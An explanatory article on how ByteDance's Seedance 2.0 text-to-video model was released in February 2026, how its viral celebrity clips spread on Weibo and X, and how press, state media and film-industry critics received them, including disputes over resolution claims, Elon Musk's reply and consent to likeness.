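# How Seedance 2.0 Videos Went Viral in February 2026 and How Creators and Critics Received Them

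## What Seedance 2.0 is and how it was released

Seedance 2.0 is a text-to-video model, an AI system that generates video from a written description. It also accepts images, video and audio as input, and produces clips of up to 15 seconds with sound. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released it in China in February 2026. Within days, users' clips spread on the Chinese platform Weibo and on X, drew a comment from Elon Musk and alarmed many people in the film industry.

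A text-to-video model generates a clip from a written instruction, called a prompt, without any filming or splicing of stored footage. Its developers train it on a very large collection of videos with descriptions, from which it learns which images and movements go with which words. Most current systems start from random visual noise and refine it over many steps into a series of frames that fits the prompt. The noise differs each time, so the same prompt yields a different clip on every run, and some clips are much better than others. How closely Seedance 2.0 follows this pattern is not public. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in the education company DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, ByteDance has not disclosed the model's architecture, size or training data, except to describe the design as "sparse", which usually means that only part of the network runs on any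 given input.

Keeping a video consistent from frame to frame is harder than making one convincing picture. At 24 frames a second, a 15-second clip holds 360 frames, and a face or a coat has to stay recognizable through all of them while moving as a solid object would. A figure that looks almost human can also bother viewers more than one that is obviously wrong. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori described this effect, known as the uncanny valley, in 1970. The complaint was still current when Seedance 2.0 appeared. An early report from the photography news site PetaPixel, *A New AI Video Model From ByteDance is Making Waves* (2026), closed with doubt that audiences would ever connect with "dead-eyed AI characters".

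### Sound, shots and reference inputs

Seedance 2.0 generates sound and picture together. One sample prompt in ByteDance's announcement, *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), describes two swordsmen in a bamboo forest. At first only rain is audible, then thunder cracks, both men charge, and the film shifts to extreme slow motion the instant their blades meet. If the soundtrack were added afterwards, someone would have to line up the thunder and the clash by hand. The model produces these sounds along with the frames, in stereo, and can add music, background noise and speech in the same pass. ByteDance's previous version, Seedance 1.5, already made synchronized sound, so the advance was handling sound and picture within one system.

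The swordsmen's prompt also calls for several camera positions, which Seedance 2.0 can supply in a single clip. Launch coverage called this "multi-shot" or "multi-lens" storytelling. Previously, users who wanted a scene with cuts typically generated each shot separately and edited the results together, and a character's face or clothes could change between shots. Seedance 2.0 generates the shots and cuts in one pass, which helps keep characters and settings consistent. In an early post that PetaPixel embedded, a Chinese AI entrepreneur described supplying a picture of his company's own martial-arts character and a hastily written prompt, and getting back a 15-second fight with camera work and sound. He wrote that his business partner had spent a day failing to achieve the same effect, while the new clip took five minutes.

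A reference input is an image, video or sound file that the user gives the model to guide its output. The user refers to each file by a label in the prompt. The Decoder's *Bytedance shows impressive progress in AI video with Seedance 2.0* reproduced a prompt telling the model to open on one uploaded image, copy the camera movement of an uploaded video, and build other parts of the scene from further pictures. In another of ByteDance's samples, the user supplies a storyboard image and three more images showing the character, setting and props, and asks for a 15-second short film that follows the storyboard.

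References also allow video-to-video generation, which starts from existing footage and changes its people, setting or style. A user can replace the person in a clip with someone from a photograph, or have the model extend a scene before its first frame or past its last. This made viral clips harder to judge, because viewers on X usually couldn't tell whether a fight scene was generated from a sentence alone or borrowed its choreography from an uploaded film, which is a different achievement.

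*Seedance 2.0* (2026), the technical report that ByteDance's Seed research team published in April, gives the model's limits on inputs and clip length. A user can supply up to 9 images, 3 video clips and 3 audio clips, but The Decoder reported an overall cap of 12 files, so nobody could reach all three maximums at once. Each generated clip runs from 4 to 15 seconds, so someone must have joined or extended clips to make any longer video that circulated in February.

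Three rival models set the standard that month. Kling 3.0, from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, had come out days earlier with automatic storyboarding and support for several subjects, according to the summary attached to Caixin's *ByteDance Unveils New AI Video Model, Sparking Rally in Chinese Tech Stocks* (2026). Sora 2 was made by OpenAI, which announced in March that it would discontinue the Sora app and API. Google's Veo 3.1 came in versions with sound, one of them at 1080p, a higher resolution than Seedance 2.0 offered. ByteDance's own tests rated all three rivals for audio quality, so sound alone cannot have set Seedance 2.0 apart. Its range of reference inputs, which ByteDance claimed was the widest in the industry, was more distinctive.

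### 720p or 2K

Much of the launch coverage said Seedance 2.0 produced "2K" video, but the *Seedance 2.0* report lists the model's native output, the frames it actually generates, as 480p or 720p. Those figures are the number of pixels along the shorter side of the frame. A widescreen 720p frame measures 1,280 by 720 pixels, or about 0.9 million. In cinema, 2K means a frame 2,048 pixels wide and usually 1,080 high, or about 2.2 million pixels. Monitor sellers often use the term for 2,560 by 1,440, or about 3.7 million. By either definition, a 2K frame has more than twice as many pixels as the largest frame in the report.

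The 2K figure traces most clearly to ByteDance. *ByteDance launch of next-gen AI video model boosts Chinese tech stocks* (Cheng, 2026), a report for the state-owned newspaper China Daily, cited the company's website for the claims that the model could export content in 2K and worked about 30 percent faster than ByteDance's previous version, Seedance 1.5. Other outlets repeated these claims less precisely. PetaPixel reported that the model generated 2K video 30 percent faster than "other models", not just Seedance 1.5. IBTimes UK's *Seedance 2.0* simply listed "high-definition 2K visuals" among the features. ByteDance's launch post of 12 February gives no resolution figure.

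The word "export" probably explains the gap. Video software can upscale a finished clip, enlarging it by estimating the missing pixels, so the exported file has a higher resolution than the model generated. *Key features of Seedance 2.0 AI video generator*, the product page on ByteDance's international AI creation site, Dreamina, shows upscaling as a separate step after generation. Cheng's article does not mention upscaling, so this is an inference, but other evidence supports it. *Uh-Oh*, an article on the filmmaking site No Film School, treated Seedance 2.0 clips as 720p and reported the promise that an outside product, the Magnific upscaler, would bring them up to 4K. By late November 2026 Dreamina was advertising a "Seedance 2.0 4K" version, but that version does not appear in the April report and has no bearing on the February clips.

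For those clips, 720p is more than enough on a phone, where many people probably watched them. A small screen also hides faults in skin, hair and background detail that a cinema screen would show.

### Two release dates

ByteDance began limited testing of Seedance 2.0 on Saturday 7 February 2026 and officially launched it on Thursday 12 February, which is why published release dates differ.

Several independent sources support a release on Saturday, 7 February. Lee, May and colleagues give that date in *China 5*, a weekly briefing from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, and so does IBTimes UK. The entrepreneur's post about his martial-arts clip has the same date, so at least one user outside the company had the model by then. Trivium China, a firm that follows Chinese policy, described a quiet weekend rollout to a limited group of users in *ByteDance’s seedance 2.0 sets a new bar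 in AI video* (2026).

Cheng dated the "pre-release version" to Sunday 8 February, a day too late to fit that post. Caixin's article has a timeline beside it, labelled as AI-generated, that gives the date as Monday 9 February. Shares in Chinese media and AI companies jumped that Monday, the first trading day after the weekend, and two well-known Chinese figures published their verdicts on the model the same day, so the timeline seems to have merged the release with the reaction to it.

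ByteDance dated its launch post Thursday, 12 February, and *ByteDance Launches Seedance 2.0 AI Video Model to Rival OpenAI, Google* (Jungco, 2026) cites Reuters for the same day. ByteDance opened the post by saying it had "recently launched" the model, which fits with some users already having access. The model's technical identifier ends in 260128, which looks like the date 28 January 2026. This suggests that ByteDance finished this version ten days before the first outside users tried it.

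### Who could use it

In February the model was open mainly to people in China. Testing began on Jimeng, ByteDance's app for making AI images and video, where only selected users had access at first. *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 goes viral as foreign users seek access*, Lu's article for the Chinese outlet Jiemian News, describes a closed test in mainland China on Jimeng and on Doubao, the company's chatbot. Lee and colleagues report that ByteDance suspended uploads of real people's faces after the model reproduced a person's voice from only a photograph. The concern was likeness, a recognizable copy of a real person's face, body or voice. The launch post required identity verification or prior legal authorization for using a real portrait as a reference.

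People outside China traded guides to downloading the Chinese apps and getting past the access barriers, and a resale market developed. Each generation on Jimeng uses credits, and users who exhaust their initial allowance need a paid membership to get more, so sellers offered both credits and ready-made accounts. Some sellers claimed to have earned more than $8,000 in two days, though this may have been advertising. The trade shows how few foreigners had a legitimate way to use the model. Lu concluded that the model became known outside China through viral videos rather than an international release.

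That release came weeks later, when ByteDance brought the model to CapCut, its video-editing app, for paying users only. According to CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026), some users in Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Malaysia, Brazil and Mexico got it first, followed by more countries in Africa, South America and the Middle East from 25 March, parts of Europe on 28 March, Japan on 31 March and the United States on 7 April. American subscribers got the model exactly two months after testing began in China. Around the same time, outside companies were selling access at about $0.30 per second of 720p video, or $4.50 for a full-length clip. A successor, Seedance 2.5, reached the app at the end of July, according to CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5* (2026).

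During those two months, most people outside China who formed an opinion of Seedance 2.0 based it on clips that others had chosen. This created a selection effect, the distortion that arises when people share and see only the best or strangest results. ByteDance made the first selection. The Decoder called the company's demonstration videos "almost certainly cherry-picked" from a larger batch, and noted that nobody yet knew how often the model reached that standard in ordinary use. Users then chose what to post, and other users chose what to share.

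Chinese creators call the first part of this routine "drawing cards", slang borrowed from games of chance for running a prompt repeatedly until something good turns up. The entrepreneur with the martial-arts clip wrote that such work used to require drawing cards across several AI models. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts and its user posts only the success, viewers can't distinguish it from a model that succeeds every time. A tester can tell the two apart by running one prompt ten times, but few people outside China could do that in February.

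Selection can also make a model look worse than it is, because bizarre failures spread easily too. They feed the contempt in the phrase "AI slop", which refers to AI-made material that people see as low-quality, careless or without artistic purpose. No Film School expressed both admiration and contempt in one article, calling Seedance 2.0 the top option for AI video just after allowing that "AI slop will always be AI slop".

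## The Weibo palace drama, the state media hashtags and Elon Musk's reply

In its report on the launch, which the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard carried, Reuters singled out a two-minute video that had drawn about a million views on Weibo. It cast the rapper Ye, formerly known as Kanye West, and the reality television star Kim Kardashian as characters at the Chinese imperial court, speaking and singing in Mandarin. Chinese viewers needed no explanation of the joke because palace dramas, serials about scheming among emperors, consorts and officials, are a staple of Chinese television.

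Seedance 2.0 generates at most 15 seconds at a time, so two minutes of film took at least eight generations, which someone had to join. The true number was probably higher, because eight is enough only if every clip runs to full length, is usable the first time and goes in uncut. With four-second clips, the shortest the model makes, the same film takes 30. The maker also had to keep two faces, their costumes and the singing consistent across the joins. Reference images help with faces and costumes, but the singing is harder to match because a change of tempo or voice between clips is easy to hear.

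ByteDance itself considered this kind of scene difficult. According to Wallstreetcn's *"The pace of development is astonishing!" Musk praised Seedance 2.0*, the weaknesses the company listed at launch included matching lip movements to speech when several people talk and keeping several characters consistent.

Reuters wrote that the model had won praise for producing "cinematic storylines with just a few prompts". The palace drama is poor evidence for that, since a person had to assemble its storyline from many separate runs. It does suggest that such films had become cheap to make. Lee and colleagues report that another user made a two-minute science-fiction short for 330.6 yuan, about $45. The work has since become easier too. The Decoder's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 breaks the 30-second barrier for AI video generation* reported that the newer model makes clips of up to 30 seconds, so a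 two-minute film would now need only four generations.

### What Weibo's figures count

Reuters also reported tens of millions of clicks on Weibo hashtags about Seedance 2.0. Each hashtag has a topic page that gathers the posts using it. Weibo counts a click every time a user opens that page, even if the user doesn't play a video. Reuters gave one total for several hashtags, so someone who opened two of the pages was counted at least twice.

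Retellings soon dropped the distinction. domain-b's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 video AI draws attention* reported the clicks as "tens of millions of views", as if people had watched the videos that often. The palace drama's million views is closer to an audience figure, though it counts viewings rather than people. On a platform with more than 500 million monthly users, tens of millions of clicks across several topics made Seedance a big technology story, but leading entertainment topics on Weibo regularly get more than that individually.

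One of the hashtags, "from DeepSeek to Seedance, China's AI has succeeded", came from Beijing Daily, a state-owned newspaper. Weibo lets an outlet use a whole headline as a hashtag, so everyone who uses it repeats the headline, including people who disagree with it. Official accounts have millions of followers and state outlets often repost one another, so their posts can produce the early burst of activity that lifts a topic onto Weibo's trending list, known as hot search. Users who don't follow Beijing Daily then see the topic there and click on it.

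The list also reflects more than interest, because Weibo sells some places on it and gives prominent ones to official news. Chinese regulators made the company suspend the list for a week in 2018 and again in 2020. Reuters did not break its total down by hashtag, so Beijing Daily's share is unknown.

The queues are better evidence of demand than the clicks, because people who wait hours for a video presumably want to use the model, whatever state media tell them about it. In a test republished as Wallstreetcn's *Seedance 2.0 Deep Evaluation* (2026), a reviewer for the Chinese technology outlet Quantum Bit advised readers to use Doubao because the queue for a video on Jimeng lasted several hours.

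Ynetnews' *China delivers another 'DeepSeek moment'* described the clips' spread abroad more suspiciously, as "what appeared to be a coordinated wave", but offered no evidence beyond the speed. The official launch on 12 February opened the model to ordinary users of Doubao and Jimeng, which could have produced a sudden surge of clips without any coordination.

The timing also helped, because China's lunar new year holiday, the Spring Festival, fell on 17 February, and hundreds of millions of people spend much of it on their phones. Lee and colleagues describe Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba spending billions of yuan on holiday promotions to win users for their AI apps. CGTN (2026), the international arm of China's state broadcaster, wrote of an "AI Spring Festival blockbuster season" that included Seedance and GLM-5, a language model from the Chinese company Zhipu. A hashtag about Zhipu's model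 topping global rankings became popular on Weibo the same week, so Seedance was one of several Chinese releases to get this kind of attention.

### The comparison with DeepSeek

The precedent was R1, the low-cost language model that the Chinese startup DeepSeek released in January 2025. The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. A "DeepSeek moment" has come to mean a Chinese AI release that surprises the West. A year after R1's release, investors were looking for DeepSeek's successor, Reuters noted.

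*Seedance 2.0 showcases both the 'fertile ground' and the 'highlight moments'* (Global Times, 2026), an editorial in the state-backed newspaper, recalled the Sputnik debate and argued that Seedance and similar innovations had "gone even further, giving rise to a wave of admiration for China" in Silicon Valley. It credited national planning, a market of 1.4 billion people and 602 million users of generative AI, whose activity gives companies data and feedback. It said DeepSeek had shown the world a cheap way to train a model, while Seedance had turned Chinese AI into a product with visible commercial prospects. The editorial also conceded that China still lagged in computing hardware.

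The Chinese original makes a weaker claim. Global Times' *Seedance 2.0展现中国AI"厚土"与"高光"* (2026), which went online late on 10 February, says that Seedance 2.0 and other Chinese AI "at one point" stirred a wave of *xianmu* (admiration or envy) in Silicon Valley. It has no phrase meaning "gone even further". Reuters quoted the stronger English version, and newspapers around the world reprinted it.

Neither version names anyone in Silicon Valley who admired Seedance. Some named figures had expressed admiration for China, but months earlier and about other things. In an October New York Times column, *Silicon Valley has China envy, and that reveals a lot about America*, Yuan (2025) described American technology leaders marvelling at Chinese infrastructure, manufacturing and DeepSeek. Andreessen Horowitz had warned that America risked being "stuck in the past" as China raced ahead. Eric Schmidt,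 the former chair of Google, and his colleague Selina Xu had urged Silicon Valley to learn from how Chinese companies build AI into daily life.

Yuan also doubted that all of this was sincere. Technology leaders can raise alarm about China's strength to win federal funding and tougher restrictions on Chinese competitors. Global Times was probably adding Seedance to this existing talk of envy.

There are few named examples from February 2026. Lee and colleagues quote an unnamed US developer who thought Chinese video models were "two full generations ahead" of publicly available American ones. A report by the state news agency Xinhua, published by Huanqiu as *中国AI为何再次令世界惊艳* ("Why Chinese AI has amazed the world again", 2026), cites unnamed American industry insiders. It also names a technology blogger who praised the model, but he is German. The remaining named example is Elon Musk, but the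 reports of his reply date from 12 February, after the editorial appeared.

R1 helped wipe close to $600 billion off the value of the American chipmaker Nvidia, whose shares fell nearly 17 percent in one day, according to Caixin's *Why ByteDance Matters More Than DeepSeek in the Global AI Race* (2026). Seedance, by contrast, reportedly lifted Chinese shares. The Decoder, citing the South China Morning Post, reported gains of as much as 20 percent among Chinese media and AI companies, and credited the new video models in general, including Kling 3.0 and Seedance.

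ByteDance has no listed shares, so investors bought companies that might profit from cheap video. The AI-generated summary beside Caixin's launch article names two, COL Group and IReader. Both own large libraries of online fiction that they could adapt. On Monday 9 February, each rose by the maximum that exchange rules allow, and both climbed again on Tuesday. COL trades on a Shenzhen board that limits daily gains to 20 percent, so the often-repeated 20 percent figure may partly reflect that limit.

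The rally fits Global Times' point about commercial prospects. Kuaishou had already reported more than $20 million in revenue from Kling in December 2025, so investors knew that people would pay for AI video. But the rally does not support the claim that Seedance went further than DeepSeek. It shows that Chinese investors expected profits at home, while R1 had made investors doubt the value of the most important company in American AI.

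Global Times was also wrong about openness. Its editorial described the release as simultaneous in China and abroad, citing a trial homepage in nine languages besides Chinese. But a translated page does not give anyone access to the model, and five days after the editorial, Ortutay (2026), in *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok's new tool is at the gates*, still described Seedance 2.0 as available only in China. The editorial also praised Chinese companies for embracing open source. ByteDance did not publish Seedance's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, whereas DeepSeek had published R1's so that anyone could download and run it.

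The newspaper continued this theme when ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 at the end of July. *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026) grouped the model with new ones from DeepSeek and MiniMax as part of "a period of concentrated breakthroughs".

### "It's happening fast"

Musk's entire reply was "It's happening fast." Reuters reported that he was answering a post praising Seedance 2.0 but did not name its writer. The reply suggests Musk agreed that progress was quick, though "it" could refer to AI video, AI in general or the upheaval in film. He did not comment on the model's quality or say whether he welcomed the change. He was also a competitor, since his company xAI makes its own video generator.

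Reuters began to exaggerate the remark in its first sentence, writing that the model had "already impressed the likes of Elon Musk". LatestLY's *ByteDance's New AI Video Model 'Seedance 2.0' Is Here* put "Even Elon Musk Is Impressed" in the headline and said he had commented on the pace of China's AI development, although his reply does not mention China. Another copy of the Reuters story, *ByteDance's AI Video Generator Creates Another DeepSeek Moment*, ran under a standfirst saying that the model "impresses Silicon Valley", but the story's only support for this was Musk's reply and the line from Global Times.

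Wallstreetcn published both Musk's exact words and an inflated version in one article. Its headline, in English translation, said Musk had praised the model and exclaimed that the pace was "astonishing". The body quoted him correctly and noted that he had not discussed technical details, but called his reply a retweet. The next day, the site republished a Quantum Bit review containing the phrase "Musk praises it angrily", probably a literal translation of *nuzan*, Chinese internet slang for praising something lavishly.

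Other reports changed "fast" to "too fast", and the most likely cause is again translation. Xinhua's Chinese version of the reply was *fazhan de tai kuai le*, which literally means "developing too fast". In everyday Chinese, though, *tai ... le* often just adds emphasis, as "so" does in "so fast!" A Chinese reader would probably take the sentence as amazement, but translating it literally back into English makes it sound like a complaint.

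Deep News' *China's AI Video Generator Gains Global Acclaim, Elon Musk Notes "Rapid Progress"* reported that Musk had shared a demonstration of the model and called its progress "too fast". Deep News' *From Seedance 2.0 to an AI Powerhouse*, which promotes technology companies in Beijing's Haidian district, quoted him as saying "Model development is moving too fast". An English reader could reasonably take that as a warning about AI safety, but nothing in his original reply supports that reading.

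Wallstreetcn argued that Musk's comment brought the model to the attention of investors and general technology enthusiasts beyond technical circles. That is plausible for readers outside China, but the share rally began before Musk replied. Deep News dated his reply to 12 February, three days after COL and IReader shares first hit their daily price limits.

### Cultural influence

Soft power is a country's ability to influence others by attraction rather than by force or payment, and Hollywood has long been one of America's main sources of it. Asia Society's essay *Cinematic Sovereignty*, published on 18 February 2026, argued that Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 could weaken that influence. The essay attributed Hollywood's strength to high-quality production at scale, access to funding and worldwide distribution. Generative video makes expensive-looking scenes cheap to produce, so filmmakers who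 use it have less need for a studio's funding. Online platforms already let them distribute their work without a studio.

If that is right, people all over the world will compete for the attention that American films used to get. The American share could then fall even if Hollywood made as many films as before, of the same quality. According to the essay, video is more influential than text because it persuades in seconds and requires no reading. The essay predicts a lot of AI slop, but also good work from storytellers who could never have afforded a film crew.

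The argument then moves from America's loss to China's gain. According to the essay, whoever supplies the most accessible video tool gains an advantage in shaping the stories people see. On 15 February, Chinese companies held five of the top ten places for text-to-video on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester that ranks models by blind votes between pairs of clips. Seedance 2.0 was too new for a full ranking, but *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* later reported it in the top two on that leaderboard and a second one. In June, *China Pulls Ahead in AI Video Race* (Gong, 2026) reported a Financial Times finding that Chinese companies led in video generation while American ones led in language models.

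However, leading in tools is different from leading in culture. A Brazilian director who uses Seedance to tell a Brazilian story has not made a Chinese film. The supplier does have some influence, because it decides which subjects the model refuses, and its choice of training footage affects what a street or a wedding looks like when the prompt leaves the details open. The essay develops neither mechanism. It closes by predicting that any single nation will find it harder to direct the global narrative, which describes influence spreading among many countries, including China, rather than passing from Hollywood to Beijing.

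The February clips fit the idea of dispersal better. The palace drama combined a Chinese genre and language with two American celebrities. Deep News listed clips of the kung fu master Ip Man fighting Iron Man and the Monkey King of Chinese legend fighting the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The clips Ynetnews saw circulating abroad were more American, with Batman against Catwoman, Jerry Seinfeld against George Costanza, and the fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt. Even with a new Chinese tool and an almost unlimited choice of subject, people still often chose Hollywood's characters and stars.

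The essay also points out that American companies often block users by country, which gives Chinese tools an opening, especially when their makers publish the weights. Alibaba had done this with its Wan video models. Seedance 2.0 was a weaker example because it was still closed to most foreigners in February. The essay's proposals for Washington include public investment in creative AI tools, clearer rules for licensing copyrighted work, and cooperation with China on watermarks and other ways of tracing where a video came from.

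## LeBron James, Will Smith and the other meme clips

Many of the clips that spread on X were simpler than the palace drama. They showed a famous person or character in a ridiculous contest or fight, and the joke was short enough to fit in a single generated clip.

### "Cooking" LeBron James

In a clip described by the sports site EssentiallySports (2026), a young girl dribbles past LeBron James, the 41-year-old Los Angeles Lakers forward, and goes up for a lay-up. CN Wire, an X account that posts Chinese market news, shared the clip on 9 February in a thread of Seedance videos. Another video in the thread showed the Monkey King, as he appears in the game Black Myth: Wukong, fighting Captain America and several monsters.

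There is little evidence that this clip was part of a trend. Yardbarker (2026) carried a syndicated copy of the same article, so the two count as one report. It doesn't name the clip's maker, give a view count, or say whether anyone posted the clip before CN Wire. Videos on X are hard to search by content, so similar clips by other people may well have been missed, but there is no documented chain of copies leading back to a first poster.

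One-on-one basketball was at least a familiar use of the model. Dreamina's *AI Basketball Video Generator*, a ByteDance promotional page, offers "realistic 1v1 matchups" and advertises Seedance 2.0's handling of dribbling and jump timing. YouMind's *Seedance 2.0 Prompts*, a prompt library, includes a streetball scene of one player against three defenders, though in stylized 3D animation. Neither page mentions James.

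James was an obvious choice for such a joke because people online had spent much of 2025 making jokes about him. In March 2025 a TikTok user released a 35-second song whose only words were James's name, and it drew about 6.7 million views within the month, according to Front Office Sports' *The Creator Behind the LeBron ‘Glazing’ Trend Sweeping TikTok* (2025). AI videos of him also filled TikTok feeds, including one that showed him as a mermaid, according to Dexerto's *LeBron James sends cease & desist to AI video company*. His lawyers sent the cease-and-desist letter to FlickUp, the company behind a tool called Interlink AI, and its founder said he took down all realistic depictions within 30 minutes. People who remember a flood of AI LeBron clips may therefore be thinking of videos made in 2025 with other companies' tools.

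### The spaghetti test

The Will Smith clips have a much clearer history. On 23 March 2023 a Reddit user posted a video made with ModelScope, an early text-to-video model, from the prompt "Will Smith eating spaghetti". A copy on Twitter (now X) passed 4.9 million views in four days, according to Know Your Meme's *AI Will Smith Eating Spaghetti*. The video was silent, and Smith shovelled pasta with his hands. Daily Dot noted that two of him appeared at one point. Dawn's *AI has finally perfected Will Smith ‘eating spaghetti’* (2025) recalled that his eyes were too far apart and that the spaghetti never reached his mouth.

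People began repeating the prompt with each new model because the scene combines several things that early models did badly. IBTimes UK's *Why the Will Smith Spaghetti Test Became AI's Strangest Benchmark* lists noodles that stretch and overlap, a hand that has to hold a fork without merging into it, and a face that has to remain Smith's while he chews. Viewers need no expertise to judge the result, because everyone knows what eating looks like and most people know Smith's face. The 2023 video also gave everyone the same baseline.

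The test is a loose measurement, though, because it has no fixed prompt, set number of attempts or scoring. Atlas Cloud's *Will Smith Eating Spaghetti*, a page from a company that sells access to AI models, offers a ready-made prompt that specifies the kitchen, the daylight, a mostly static camera and realistic hand motion, and includes the instruction to "avoid exaggerated deformation". That gives a model more guidance than ModelScope got from the original prompt, which was four words long.

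Later models may also have had better training material. In February 2024, days after OpenAI announced its first Sora model, Smith posted a parody on Instagram in which he pretended to be an AI version of himself eating spaghetti. It got more than 164,000 likes in three hours, and some users reposted it without context to trick people into thinking it was AI-generated. Real footage of the scene used in the test was now widely shared, but it is unknown whether any developer trained on it.

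Other models had largely passed the test before Seedance 2.0 appeared. In a 2025 version made with Google's Veo 3, Smith used a fork and his face moved fairly naturally. Dawn declared the scene "perfected" that July. By early February 2026, a Kling 3.0 version showed him eating and talking with a younger companion, all from one prompt, according to TechRadar's *Will Smith eating spaghetti was peak AI chaos in 2023*. The Seedance versions that users posted on 11 February drew comments like "mind blowing", and IBTimes UK wrote that early demonstrations suggested the model had largely "solved" the problem.

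Company policy had also begun to affect the results. A Mashable article from 10 February, which a blog reposted as *Will Smith attends Apple Original Films'* (2026), reported that Sora and Veo 3.1 blocked the Will Smith prompt on copyright grounds. A successful Seedance clip of Smith therefore shows both that the model could produce a good likeness and that ByteDance's filters allowed it.

The best-known Seedance clip of Smith shows him fighting a red-eyed monster made of spaghetti. Tangermann's *New AI Video Generator Is So Impressive That It's Scaring Hollywood* lists it among the videos that went viral soon after the launch, along with the one of Ye and Kim Kardashian. The change from eating to fighting makes sense because the 2023 video was funny mainly for its failures, and a convincing video of Smith eating wouldn't be much of a joke.

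Seedance 2.0 made the spaghetti monster more realistic, but the joke was already part of the meme almost three years earlier. In the last days of March 2023, Twitter users posted "Will Smith eating a spaghetti monster" and a clip in which the spaghetti eats Smith. GOOD's *AI ups the ante in new video* reported that a later version of the second joke, with cheerful music, circulated after Smith's parody.

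### Otters and crossover fights

Another viral clip recast the characters of the sitcom Friends as otters. Unlike in the Smith clips, viewers have to recognize the characters without the actors' faces. Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has for years tested new image and video models by asking for an otter using wifi on a plane, but it is unknown whether the maker of the Friends clip had this in mind.

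Crossovers, which bring together characters from different films or series, were more common. Ulanoff found social media "flooded" with them in late February, as he wrote in TechRadar's *I’ve been watching Seedance 2.0 videos so you don’t have to*. He had seen Marvel's Doctor Strange fight DC's Superman and the cast of The Office meet Iron Man. He had also seen at least two rematches between Neo and Agent Smith, who are both from The Matrix.

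Other clips drew on Chinese and Hong Kong culture. *AI Gone Wild*, an article on RADII, a site about Chinese youth culture, described Jet Li fighting Jackie Chan in an old movie setting, and the Hong Kong comedian Stephen Chow with the basketball player Kawhi Leonard in a scene from one of Chow's films. In another clip, the Snowman King, mascot of the cheap ice cream and tea chain Mixue, fought robots representing the coffee chains Luckin and Starbucks.

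Fans were arguing about who would win such fights long before AI video. Studios seldom film them, because rival companies own the characters and would have to agree on terms. Someone with a video model can ignore who owns the characters, which is a large part of the appeal and the main reason studios objected.

### Why people copied these formats

Nobody appears to have measured why some Seedance clips spread further than others, and the clips available to study are mostly the ones that succeeded. Still, the successful formats share some practical advantages.

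Viewers can compare a famous face with their memory of it, so a good likeness impresses them immediately. Millions of people would notice if Will Smith's nose changed slightly between shots, but the same change would be hard to spot in an invented character.

A fight shows off movement, the model's main selling point. Videomaker's *ByteDance releases Seedance 2.0 AI video generator* noted that ByteDance advertised "exceptional motion stability". An early post that PetaPixel embedded called the model's motion accuracy "seriously mind-blowing". Grappling is hard to generate because the two people's limbs keep touching and hiding one another.

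But fight scenes also make faults harder to see, because fast action gives viewers little time to inspect any one frame. Fighters don't need to talk either, which avoids the trouble with lip movements that ByteDance had acknowledged. Faults were easier to see in the slower clips that Ulanoff watched. In a comedy set in a restaurant he noticed a 12-piece band of identical musicians, and in a time-travel story nobody blinked. Action didn't hide every fault, though, and he wrote that bodies in virtually all Seedance clips sometimes moved as if they had no bones.

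Viewers can tell from an absurd premise that a clip is a joke. They don't need a label to know that Smith never fought a pasta monster, and they can take a strange movement as part of the fun, though it would spoil a scene in a serious drama.

These ideas are also easy to copy. A user can keep "X fights Y" and change the names, or take a finished prompt from a library such as YouMind's. ByteDance encouraged this. CapCut's *Seedance 2.0 For Meme Remixes* (2026), a guide from May, recommends short clips, often 6 to 15 seconds long, that people can follow on a phone.

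Good results could take more work than the posts implied. Ulanoff suspected that creators who boasted of using a "single prompt" were being "somewhat disingenuous", so he questioned Christopher Gwinn, the Hollywood digital creator who made the restaurant comedy. Gwinn had based every shot on one still image from Nano Banana, Google's image model. He described the action to Seedance and let it generate most of the dialogue, sometimes adjusting a line and running the prompt again. Then he cut the shots together in ordinary editing software. A 15-second fight needs less of this work, which probably helps explain why there were so many more fights than comedies.

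A later format replaced the celebrity with the user. The photo-editing company Picsart described "henshin" videos, from the Japanese word for transformation, as the biggest Seedance trend. Users upload a photo of themselves in normal clothes and ask for a cinematic transformation. Picsart sells tools for making these videos, so its ranking may be partly promotion. But the format gives every user a reason to make their own, and it avoids the question of a celebrity's consent. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reported that the version of Seedance in CapCut blocked input images containing real faces, which made it a poor fit for the format.

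### Amusement and complaints

RADII's coverage was the most enthusiastic, calling the launch "straight-up chaos in the best way" and urging readers to remix the videos before lawyers stopped them, though it also complained that the celebrities had never agreed to any of it. No Film School's *Seedance 2.0 Videos Continue to Break the Internet* was less amused. It observed that each video seemed to go more viral than the last, but found few AI videos, if any, as inspiring as a favorite film. It suggested that aspiring filmmakers might do just as well with a camera, a script and some friends.

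EssentiallySports complained most directly about humiliation, calling the LeBron clip embarrassing for a player of his stature and objecting that the video was a polished demonstration with nothing to mark it as satire. It was more concerned that a company worth over $330 billion could use a realistic copy of an athlete to advertise a product without asking him.

That argument depends on ByteDance having made or commissioned the clip, which the article assumes but does not establish. The post it embeds comes from CN Wire, and an ordinary user could have made the video. The article says that many people found the clip embarrassing but quotes none of them, so it is weak evidence of public anger. It is also inconsistent about realism, describing an "animated version" of James in one place and a "hyper-realistic" one in another. The point about consent holds whoever made the clip, though losing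 to a child at basketball is mild compared with the earlier deepfakes the article mentions, some of which showed James twerking or fighting other players.

Ulanoff extended the objection to actors, who in effect have to play their best-known characters again without having agreed to it. In Information Age's *China's Seedance AI video model freaks out Hollywood*, Professor Weatherall considered the "personal, moral, emotional harms" of imitating identifiable people more worrying than the commercial harm to companies such as Disney. She said private individuals were also at risk. They have less protection than James, whose lawyers quickly got results from FlickUp.

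In July 2026 ByteDance's business-services arm, BytePlus, promoted Seedance 2.5 with a video revisiting famous moments from the career of the English footballer Michael Owen. Owen seems to have agreed to take part, as BytePlus described the video as a story it was sharing "with" him. Moore (2026), a venture capitalist, reposted it on X and predicted a "massive shift" to AI-generated video if the public version came close to that quality.

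## The Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fight

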